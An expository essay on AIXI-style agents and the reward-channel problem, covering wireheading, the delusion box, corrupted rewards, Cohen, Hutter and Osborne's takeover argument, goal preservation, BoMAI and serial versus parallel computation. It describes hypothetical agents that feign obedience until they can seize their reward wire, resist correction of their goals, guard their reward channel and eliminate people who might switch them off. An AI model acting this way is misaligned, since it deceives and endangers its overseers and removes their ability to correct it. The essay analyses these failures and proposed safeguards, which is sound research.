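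An agent that faces permanent shutdown can also wait. If it puts its chances of success at 60 percent, it does better to keep working for a reward of 0.7 per step while it studies the wire, then act once its estimate passes the threshold. Until then, its record would look the same as that of an agent with no interest in the wire, so a long history of obedience is weak evidence that the operators are safe.

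### The gridworld with a tempting tile

Aslanides (2016) demonstrated the fifth premise in software with *AIXIJS*, a set of browser programs in which approximations of AIXI explore small mazes. In the usual maze, the agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward. The wireheading version adds a blue tile that lets the agent modify its sensors, so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest number the software can safely represent.

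At first the agent explored normally, searching for the dispenser. It could plan six steps ahead, and as soon as the blue tile came within that range, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. Afterwards it did nothing useful, because every action brought the same enormous reward.

The demonstration is a clear illustration, but it does not test the harder premises. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stood on one, so its models must already have described what the tile would do. The designer put the tile within reach and made it give far more reward than the intended task could. The experiment does show the effect of the horizon, since the tile did not influence the agent until the two were six steps apart.

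Aslanides remarks that wireheading is, almost by definition, the most rational thing for an agent to do if it wants to maximise reward. Some defenders of AIXI use this to answer the objection, arguing that an agent that gets the most reward has made no error. That is a good answer if the objection is that AIXI reasons badly. But Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of general intelligence that people could apply to problems such as driving a car, so it also matters whether AIXI does what its designers want. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which builds on AIXI, accepts that AIXI is an optimal reinforcement learner but concludes that it "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually hijacks its reward.

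### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked whether other goals would save an agent from this. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. At each step the agent's action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The second part acts on the world in the ordinary way, and the world returns an observation $o^e_t$. The first part is a program for the box, which turns that observation into the one the agent actually receives:

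$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box starts out passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? | What it programs the box to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number | Yes | A reward of 1, whatever happens |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | The shortest such observations |
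| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | Any predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Not consistently | Nothing that lasts |

For the reward-seeking agent, which includes AIXI, they derive a point by which it must have started using the box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it ignores a real box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ a step, since it pays 1 if the box works. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The first quantity is larger when

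$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an average reward of 0.7, that is about 77 percent. The bound assumes the worst case for using the box and the best case for ignoring it, so an agent that could test the box and return to its task would start using it much earlier.

The goal-seeking agent's designers specify an achievement instead of a number, but the agent can still fake the achievement, because its utility depends on what it observes. Its utility halves with each step of delay. If a convincing fake takes 3 steps and the real achievement takes 10, the agent will use the box once it gives the box more than a $2^{-7}$ chance of working, or about 0.8 percent. The prediction-seeking agent has even less reason to engage with the world, because the world is harder to predict than a box that only ever shows zeros.

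The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, prefers to avoid the box. If it writes the box's program itself, the output teaches it little about the world, and it can rule out more hypotheses by observing the world directly. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. That conclusion depends on what the designers want, since an agent that values only learning about a house is of little use to someone who needs the floor cleaned.

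Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that knows its environment. The result for the reward-seeking agent needs the least argument, because the box gives it exactly what its utility function measures.

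### When the channel includes a person

The box sits between the agent and the world, but the source of the reward may be a human. In his 2011 paper on value learning, Daniel Dewey argued that agents like AIXI would modify whatever generates their rewards, and his argument applies here too. Muehlhauser and Hibbard give the example of an agent that depends on human users for reward and therefore tries to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. The agent doesn't need access to exposed wiring to do this. If a supervisor rewards good work seven times in ten and a machine would reward it every time, the agent would get more reward by replacing the supervisor with the machine.

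Dewey's paper led to an argument about how far the problem extends. Tyler (2011) recommended the paper in a newsgroup thread named after it, *Learning What to Value*, and another participant, Curt Welch, objected that Dewey's proposed alternatives would wirehead too. Welch argued that any machine that maximises a value must contain hardware that calculates the value, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent could modify that hardware whether people described it as part of the agent or the environment. Tyler thought the location made some difference, because designers can build a goal into an internal critic, while an agent with an external one has to work out the goal from a reward signal. But Tyler conceded that this might not matter much for wireheading, and expected systems like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care.

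Welch's point shows that the second premise holds for every machine people might build, but it doesn't show this for the first premise, because a machine can contain hardware that calculates a value without choosing its actions to raise that hardware's output.

### When the agent wants the true reward

An agent that wanted the reward its designers intended, and treated the number it received only as evidence, would have no motive to corrupt the number. Everitt and colleagues show that this change of motive is not enough. They model the world as a set of states, each with a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$, so that the agent observes

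$$\hat R(s)=C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr).$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an optimal agent that knew the true environment from the start. The paper's first theorem is that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

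The proof pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are reversed but the robot observes the same rewards. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In the first world, both observations are accurate. In the second, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen, and the corruption flips both numbers. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends 80 percent of its time in the shower, its true reward averages 0.8 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. The two averages add up to 1 whatever the robot does, so in at least one of the worlds it gets no more than half the reward available.

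Everitt and colleagues recognise that such a broad theorem proves little about realistic cases, because it leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore consider a much easier problem, in which at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even then, they construct worlds in which both kinds of Bayesian agent do almost as badly as possible.

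Suppose an agent can choose among ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If it maximises observed reward, it settles in the room that shows 1. Suppose also that only two rooms are corrupt: the room showing 1 is really worth 0.1, and the room showing 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less true reward at every step, forever, than it would in the best room. An agent that maximises expected true reward also comes to prefer one room, given almost any prior, and there is a world with the same observations in which that room is really worth 0.1. The agent can't discover the mistake, because it learns about a room's reward only from inside that room, where the corruption applies.

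Both theorems concern the worst case, so they don't predict that an agent will usually do this badly. But they show that correcting AIXI's motive wouldn't be enough for someone who wants the task done, because an agent with the right motive would still lack the evidence to act on it if it could learn only from rewards.

### Whether a wireheading agent would neglect itself

According to the notes on Tyler's video, wireheading would endanger an agent's long-term survival. Hutter expected for a similar reason that AIXI would not "take drugs". A drug user may stop eating, as the rats did. If AIXI similarly neglected its own upkeep, it would soon break down or lose power, which would limit the problem.

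Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug addict, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. It needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. AIXI also counts the rewards it would lose by dying. Hutter's consideration is therefore a reason for AIXI to wirehead carefully and plan for its own maintenance, not a reason to abstain. It is a stronger reason to abstain for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to lose sight of the real world to use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place for its delusion by hiding, negotiating with threats or eliminating them.

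Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are much more pessimistic in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) than Hutter was in 2012. They consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this, because every reward for a good result is also a reward that somebody sent. The agent then has an incentive to intervene in how rewards are sent.

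The argument needs several assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- The agent can form the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal, as a person could.
- It weighs the cost of an experiment against the value of what it would learn.
- It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis.
- It can test the hypothesis cheaply.
- Some available course of action would let it intervene.
- It can defeat the people who try to stop it.

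AIXI meets the first two by construction, and whether it meets the third depends on its reference machine. The others depend on where it is deployed. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog article on the paper, points out that a system with only a few restricted actions may have no way to intervene, but that internet access could give an advanced system many ways to do so. It also compares an agent competing with humans to AlphaGo, which defeated the best human Go players.

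An agent that has taken over its reward channel can still lose it. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at each of 990 steps, but at every step there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone will permanently cut the wire. Its expected total is about 629. Halving the risk raises the total to about 781. Guarding the wire doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the channel delivers a reward of 1 whatever its arms are doing, so it will do so even if that lowers the risk only slightly. The agent in Aslanides's maze was idle after its takeover only because nothing in the maze could undo the takeover.

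The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that, given their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. The step from guarding the reward channel to taking all available energy is the least secure part of the argument. It assumes that more energy always adds a little safety and that seizing it doesn't create a greater danger than it removes. An agent that could protect its channel from all interference might have no use for more energy. But the survival objection is no reason to expect restraint, because an agent that cares about its survival has more reason to remove the people who might switch it off.

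### Systems that learn from reward without planning for it

This argument applies to an agent that plans for reward, as AIXI does by definition. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained systems do not generally pursue reward itself. A training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it, and the resulting system may never represent the reward. If a cleaning robot never touched its reward wire during training, the training has not strengthened any tendency to touch it.

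If Turner is right, the first premise fails for many systems, but not for every learning method. Everitt and colleagues point out that tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state, converges in the limit to the policy that maximises observed reward, at least in simple settings. To do so, it must try every action in every state many times, including the actions that corrupt the channel. A large system trained on a small fraction of possible situations has no such guarantee and may learn something else. This is only partly reassuring, because the boat-racing agent ruined its races without any plan to seize its reward channel.

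## Responses to the reward-channel problem

To remove or limit AIXI's motive for seizing its reward channel, designers can change the agent's goal, how it evaluates its own future, or how much it can gain. The cleaning robot that gets its reward from a camera and an inspection program is a useful example for comparing these proposals. It can clean the floor, hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, or cut the program's cable and send itself a reward of 1.

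### Moving the calculation inside the agent

Tim Freeman, who defended AIXI in the LessWrong debate on Tyler's list, thought wireheading could be fixed by a small change that has the agent generate its reward values internally instead of observing them. Tyler replied that this makes no difference.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, the LessWrong contributor Anja replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function $u$, which gives a value to every possible history. In AIXI's formula, $u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)$ takes the place of the sum of rewards. Anja compares the original rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent tries to raise as high as possible although it cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment.

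This makes the robot's inspection program part of the formula. The cable no longer carries a reward, so the robot gains nothing by cutting it. But the photograph works as well as before, because the utility still depends on the images. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function of this type, and it uses the delusion box. Tyler's reply is therefore right about the photograph but too strong about the cable, at least for AIXI, which has no hypotheses about changes to its own formula.

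Histories include actions, so the designers could assign a low utility to any history in which the robot hangs up a photograph. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen (2012) objects that such a prohibition would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. If the designers forbid photographs, the robot can smear the lens until the dirt blurs, or turn the camera to face a clean wall.

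### Utility that depends on the program

Mennen's own proposal starts from the observation that the world's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. The utility function can therefore take the program $q$ as an input. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over programs, so Mennen moves the rewards inside that sum and replaces them with a utility:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

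Suppose the robot gives 90 percent of its weight to programs in which the photograph of a clean floor only covers the lens, and 10 percent to programs in which covering the lens with it also makes the real floor clean. Utility is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. The camera shows a clean floor under all these programs, so Anja's robot values the photograph at 1. Mennen's robot values it at 0.1, and will clean instead if cleaning succeeds more than one time in ten. Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading.

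In principle, a utility function over histories could produce the same behaviour. It would give each history the probability-weighted average of Mennen's utilities over the programs that fit it, so the history with the photograph would be worth 0.1. But the designers would have to build AIXI's weights into the utility function, and no computer can calculate those exactly.

Mennen's function is easier to define than to write, because it has to find the floor in every one of AIXI's programs, which share only the format of their actions and percepts. One program might simulate atoms, while another keeps a table with an entry for each room. A rule that looks up the table entry would not work on the program that simulates atoms. Designers of a chess program avoid this problem because they know how it stores the board.

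One LessWrong commenter pointed out a further problem. If the real world is more complex than any program in the hypothesis class, AIXI never evaluates the utility of the world's true state. It evaluates approximations that have kept their weight because they predict percepts well, and these may be poor guides to utility. For example, a program that models only what the camera can see might predict every image correctly but include no dirt beneath the sofa to remove.

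### Goals stated in a learned model

Bill Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of the environment first and then look for the goal in it. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, this avoids wireheading if the agent has some foreknowledge of an environment that involves chance, has a utility function instead of a reward, and applies that function to its internal model of the environment.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent spends a training period learning about its environment and then adopts the single most probable model of its history $h$:

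$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the history. The model has hidden states $z$, such as the condition of the floor, and the agent averages its utility over them:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z).$$

Hibbard tested the idea on a toy world with three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, which gives it a delusion box. The variables follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. An agent that blinded itself could rely on the cycle for a while, but after 50 steps the chance of at least one such error would be about 40 percent. Hibbard proved that the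 agent does not overwrite its observations, because it needs them to guess accurately.

The photograph would similarly hinder a robot that has to remove dirt wherever it appears, because the robot would no longer see the next spill. This reason to avoid the photograph disappears in a world without chance, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Such an agent gains nothing from the photograph, but it also has no reason to keep the lens clear. Hibbard argues from two worked examples and does not prove a theorem for a broad class of agents.

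The need for foreknowledge is a more serious limitation. The designers have to describe the goal, perhaps with text or images, before the agent has a model, and the agent then looks for something in its model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. A false match could be worse. If the designers use a set of photographs to specify a clean floor for a robot, the closest match in the robot's model might be the image on its camera's sensor. The robot could then achieve the goal by hanging a photograph in front of the camera.

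### Which utility functions AIXI can have

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI's goal from a sum of rewards to a utility function, so this version of AIXI does not need rewards. The utility function can assign any non-negative value to each finite or infinite history, as long as the function is continuous.

Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. For any infinite history $\omega$, the highest and lowest utilities among the histories that share its first $n$ steps must both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. Suppose a clean room is worth 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, and so on. After ten days, the remaining days can add at most 1/1024 to the total. By contrast, the goal "the room eventually becomes clean and stays clean forever" is not continuous, because after any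 finite number of steps the goal could still be either met or missed.

Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so pressing later is always better, but an agent that never presses gets 0. Mennen had used nearly the same example to argue for a similar condition.

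Some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts, so the designers also have to decide how to value a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the probability that these programs don't assign to any next percept. Martin and colleagues treated it as the chance of death, in which case the designers give the unfinished history its own utility. It could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, so a cautious agent would assume the worst possible continuation.

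Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change which action the agent prefers. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky action has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards on successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. The risky policy then has a value of 4/3, so the cautious agent prefers it.

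The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. If all rewards are negative, the cautious agent has no reason to seek death, because it assigns the lowest possible reward to the missing part of the history.

The theorem establishes which utility functions give AIXI an optimal policy. Designers could still choose one that the agent can satisfy by showing its sensors a photograph, because the utility depends on the history of actions and percepts.

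### An agent that values knowledge

The goal of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem of vocabulary, because it refers to nothing in the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives its utility at the end of its life as

$$u(h)=-\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that reproduce the history. Every percept that rules out programs lowers $\rho(h)$ and so raises the utility.

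Suppose the remaining programs have a total weight of 0.4. Programs with half of that weight predict that the camera will show a wet floor, and the rest predict a dry one. Looking at the floor leaves a weight of 0.2, for a utility of −0.2. If the robot instead covers the lens with a photograph it has already seen, nearly all the remaining programs predict the same image, so the weight stays close to 0.4 and the utility close to −0.4. The robot therefore keeps the lens clear, since looking at the floor gives the higher utility.

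The same curiosity might lead the robot to tip over a bin to see where the rubbish rolls. Real randomness is another problem for this formula. Static on an untuned television lowers $\rho(h)$ with every image but teaches the robot nothing useful, so the robot might watch it indefinitely.

### Learning the goal from the reward

Daniel Dewey's value learners start out uncertain about their own utility function. They treat their observations as evidence about which of several candidates is correct, and maximise expected utility across those candidates. The designers must specify what counts as evidence about the goal, but they do not have to write down the goal itself. The robot would treat the number from the inspection program as information about what its owner wants.

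In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that this may change nothing. Their example uses a chess-playing agent, but it also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot assigns a two-thirds probability to its owner disliking dirt, in which case a dirty floor is worth −1, and a one-third probability to its owner liking dirt, in which case it is worth 1. Leaving the floor as it is would be worth 0 either way.

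If the robot tips a bin onto the floor and fixes its reward at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 in a dirty room. That is possible only if the owner likes dirt, so the robot becomes certain that the owner does and values the dirty room at 1. The robot has tampered with the evidence so that it supports a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter proved that an unrestricted agent of this kind values every action at exactly its expected reward, so it wireheads whenever an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

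Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. The robot can predict the reward in a state $s$ in two ways. Its model of the world, including the cable, gives a probability $B(r\mid s)$ for each reward $r$. Its beliefs about what the owner wants give another, $C(r\mid s)$. The robot may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward in every state the action might lead to.

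| Action | Reward of 1 according to $B$ | Reward of 1 according to $C$ | Permitted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the floor and the reward alone | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Tip the bin, leave the reward alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Tip the bin, fix the reward at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | – |

Everitt and Hutter proved that every permitted action has the value

$$V(a)=\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s),$$

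where $C(u)$ is the probability the agent gives to the candidate utility function $u$. The observed reward no longer appears, so the robot cannot gain by changing it. The robot can still learn from the reward it receives after a permitted action. The designers do not need a list of forbidden tricks, and they do not need to know how the robot's memory represents the camera.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The reward-maximiser always chose a state in which tampering fixed the reward at its maximum of 3. The restricted agent inferred the candidates' probabilities from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, its permitted actions led only to states without tampering.

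The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the robot's two predictions agree whenever nothing has interfered with the reward. Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this agreement for a rich set of candidates. Some harmless tampering still passes the test. Both candidates predict a reward of 0 if the robot leaves the floor alone, so the robot may fix its reward at 0 in that case, though it gains nothing from this.

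A more serious problem arises if one of the candidates is "the owner wants this number to be high". That candidate fits every reward the robot could observe, with or without tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter. But the argument Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published in 2022 applies to any agent without a strong initial bias against this candidate, so the designers would have to ensure that the prior includes that bias.

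Their model also treats the owner's goal as fixed, but a real robot might persuade the owner to like dust. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this corrupting the reward generator and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the robot uses the owner's values from before it arrived, it gains nothing by persuading the owner. But it would also ignore changes of mind that its persuasion didn't cause, such as the owner objecting to its cleaning fluid after developing an allergy.

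### Whether the agent keeps its goal

A carefully chosen goal is of little use if the agent replaces it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can choose a new utility function as part of any action. It distinguishes three kinds of agent by how they evaluate their future.

Suppose the robot has ten steps left. If it keeps its present goal, it gets a utility of 0.7 per step. It could adopt the goal "everything is worth 1", but it would then stop cleaning, and the room would be worth only 0.1 per step by its present goal.

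| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future goal | The present policy | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present goal | The present policy | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | The present goal | The policy it will actually have | 7 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, while the ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its goal and so might damage it by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is one such agent, because it expects to make perfect decisions whatever happens to its hardware.

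The realistic agent keeps its goal in the sense that, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original goal in every situation that actually arises. It may make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. Hibbard had proved only that there is an optimal policy that doesn't self-modify, which is also true for the ignorant agent.

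This result assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its percepts nor its utility depends on the modification itself. It also shows only that the agent will preserve its utility function. A realistic robot whose goal is for the camera to show a clean floor will keep that goal and hang up the photograph.

A realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal. If the designers notice the problem with the photograph and try to rewrite the goal, the robot will resist, because the new goal would lead to worse results as judged by its current one. Everitt and colleagues add that if learning about values changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore in ways that lower its expected utility. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent avoids the conflict with learning because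 it judges outcomes using the beliefs about the goal that it will hold after seeing the reward.

### A sealed room and a short episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter) keeps the reward but limits what an agent can gain by seizing power. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside, but the results would come too late to affect that episode's reward.

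Under these conditions, the cleaning robot would have no reason to seize the power supply or guard the camera against next year's repairs. It might still hang up the photograph or talk the operator into giving it a higher reward, because it would benefit from either before the door opened. A short episode gives some protection even against these tactics. In the earlier example, a takeover that took ten steps was never worthwhile with fewer than 34 steps left.

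BoMAI also has to learn how its rewards work, and it could learn the wrong model. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number an outside computer stores after the door opens. This model could predict the rewards inside the room perfectly but would give BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outside computer. To discourage such models, BoMAI's prior gives less weight to models that need more memory. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually stops relying on models that make its reward depend on the outside world, with a probability that the designers can bring as close to 1 as they like by making this penalty strong enough.

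The proof assumes that the true environment is in BoMAI's hypothesis class, and that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than an accurate model in which they do not. The second assumption is plausible, because simulating the outside world takes extra memory, but it has not been proved. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes so that BoMAI can explore, and BoMAI's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Both results concern the long run. They don't specify how many episodes must pass before the agent is safe, and they don't help if the room isn't completely sealed.

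### What the designers have to specify

Reward is popular because a person can give it without defining the task. The owner of a cleaning robot can press a button whenever the room looks clean, without saying what "clean" means. Everitt and Hutter compare what the alternatives require. Designers must give a utility-function agent the whole function, and a value learner needs a rule that connects observations to possible goals. Everitt and Hutter's own agent needs a prior over goals that agrees with its predictions of reward.

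These designs can remove the incentive to seize the reward signal, because the agent no longer maximises it. But the designers have to define a clean floor, or the evidence for one, in terms that apply to whatever model the robot learns. A mistake in that definition may also be harder to correct, because a robot that judges the future by the mistaken definition has a reason to resist correction from the start. An owner who rewards the robot through a camera can take down the photograph and rewrite the inspection program, at least until the robot can prevent this.

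## A serial machine as the model of a parallel world

Tyler's third objection is that AIXI uses a serial machine to model a parallel world. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program for a Turing machine, which changes one symbol at a time, while in the physical world many things change at once. This objection is separate from the one about the single stream of reward, because an agent whose hypotheses ran on a parallel machine could still receive one reward number per cycle.

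In the comments on the LessWrong post *brief break*, Tyler also objected to basing a measure of simplicity on a "crappy, serial model of computation" unless someone actively defends the choice. Shane Legg, who had written a thesis on AIXI, replied that a serial machine can trivially simulate a parallel one, and that this kind of complexity measures how short a description is, not how much computing it takes to carry it out.

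### A row of cells that change together

Legg's reply is easy to check on a small parallel world. One such world is a row of $n$ cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every clock tick, all the cells simultaneously take the value their left neighbour had, except the leftmost, which becomes 0. The row 1000 therefore becomes 0100, then 0010.

A serial program has to visit the cells one at a time. If it overwrites them from left to right, it sets the first cell to 0, copies that new 0 into the second cell, and loses the 1. To avoid this, the program can keep the old row, write the new values into a second row, and swap the two rows once it has visited every cell. It then produces the same sequence of rows as the parallel world.

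The extra instructions loop over the cells, store the new values in a second row and swap the two rows. They are the same length for ten cells as for ten billion. Suppose they take 100 bits. The program must also specify $n$, which takes about 20 bits for a million cells, but so must a program for a parallel machine. The running time, however, grows with the row, because the serial machine needs at least $n$ steps for each tick.

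This extra time makes no difference to AIXI. Its weights depend only on the length of each program, and in the theory a cycle consists of one action and one percept, whether the percept takes ten steps to compute or a trillion.

A world without a shared clock is not much harder to simulate. If two distant cells can't affect each other within a tick, the program can update them in either order and get the same result. If the order matters and is random, the world is a noisy environment, and AIXI's hypothesis class also contains noisy environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

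The reply requires the parallel world to be computable. Legg thought this reasonable, because we know of no well-defined physical process that a Turing machine cannot compute. Legg applied this to chaotic and quantum systems too, though some of them would take an enormous amount of computing.

### The invariance theorem

The fixed cost of 100 bits is an example of a general result. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes machine $U$ print the string $x$. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

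$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\leq c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program for $U$ that reads and runs programs written for $V$. Putting the interpreter in front of a program for $V$ gives a program that runs on $U$. The interpreter always has the same length, so $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$. The theorem also holds if $V$ is a parallel machine.

A similar bound holds for prediction. Let $M_U(x)$ be the probability that the universal prior on $U$ gives to a sequence that begins with $x$. Each program for $V$ has a counterpart on $U$ that is longer by the $c$ bits of the interpreter, so

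$$M_U(x)\geq 2^{-c}M_V(x),\qquad\text{or}\qquad -\log_2 M_U(x)\leq -\log_2 M_V(x)+c.$$

The quantity $-\log_2 M_U(x)$ is the predictor's total loss on $x$. It loses 1 bit for each symbol it predicted with probability 1/2, 2 bits for each symbol it predicted with probability 1/4, and so on.

According to Legg, many simple Turing machines can simulate each other with a few hundred bits of input. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, changing machines adds at most 300 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that averages 0.0003 bits per prediction. The total loss also limits the number of mistakes on a binary sequence. A predictor that favours the wrong bit gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake adds at least 1 bit to its loss. If the predictor on $V$ would lose 500 bits in total, the one on $U$ loses at most 800 and can favour the wrong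 bit at most 800 times.

Legg considered this overhead negligible for anyone with several kilobytes of data, since 300 bits is less than 40 bytes. No single bound covers all possible machines, so Legg had to exclude some, and Tyler wanted to know on what grounds. Tyler also pointed out that a difference of only 100 bits changes the relative weight of two theories by a factor of $2^{100}$, which could matter a great deal when scientists compare short theories.

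Legg answered the second point by saying that data soon outweigh the factor. This is true if the theories make different predictions about data that will arrive. If the less favoured theory gives each observation twice the probability that its rival does, 100 observations cancel a factor of $2^{100}$. But if the theories make the same predictions about everything the predictor will observe, the factor never changes. This doesn't harm a pure predictor, which makes the same predictions whichever theory it favours, but it can greatly harm AIXI, because AIXI's actions affect which observations it makes.

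### Where running time counts

Tyler's complaint about serial machines is stronger against versions of AIXI that limit computing time. Suppose AIXItl's limit is a billion steps per cycle and the agent must forecast a world of a million cells. A serial candidate program that updates every cell can look at most 1,000 ticks ahead before it must act. On a parallel machine with a processor for each cell, a candidate could look up to a billion ticks ahead in the same number of steps. A strategy that needs 10,000 ticks of foresight might therefore be available only on the parallel machine. Hutter's claim that AIXItl outperforms every other agent under the same limits is relative to what the machine can do in one step.

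Shortcuts can narrow the gap. Suppose each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, and the agent sees a single cell. Its observation after $T$ ticks then depends on the starting states of at most $2T+1$ cells, and a program can compute it with $T^2$ cell updates. For 1,000 ticks that is a million updates, even if the row has a trillion cells.

Some priors penalise slow programs without excluding them. The best known is Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. A closely related measure, from Leonid Levin, gives a program $q$ that runs for $t(q)$ steps a cost of

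$$\ell(q)+\log_2 t(q),$$

so that doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of length. The table applies this to the row of cells, comparing a serial machine with a parallel one that updates the whole row in a single step.

| Cells in the row | Extra instructions | Serial steps per tick | Cost of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 1 million | 100 bits | 1 million | 20 bits |
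| $10^{80}$ | 100 bits | $10^{80}$ | 266 bits |

The last row has about as many cells as the observable universe has atoms, and even there the time adds no more than the few hundred bits that Legg was prepared to accept. But the number of added bits grows with the size of the world. An invariance theorem for Levin's measure needs machines that can simulate each other with at most a fixed slowdown. A serial machine and a parallel machine with ever more processors do not meet that condition.

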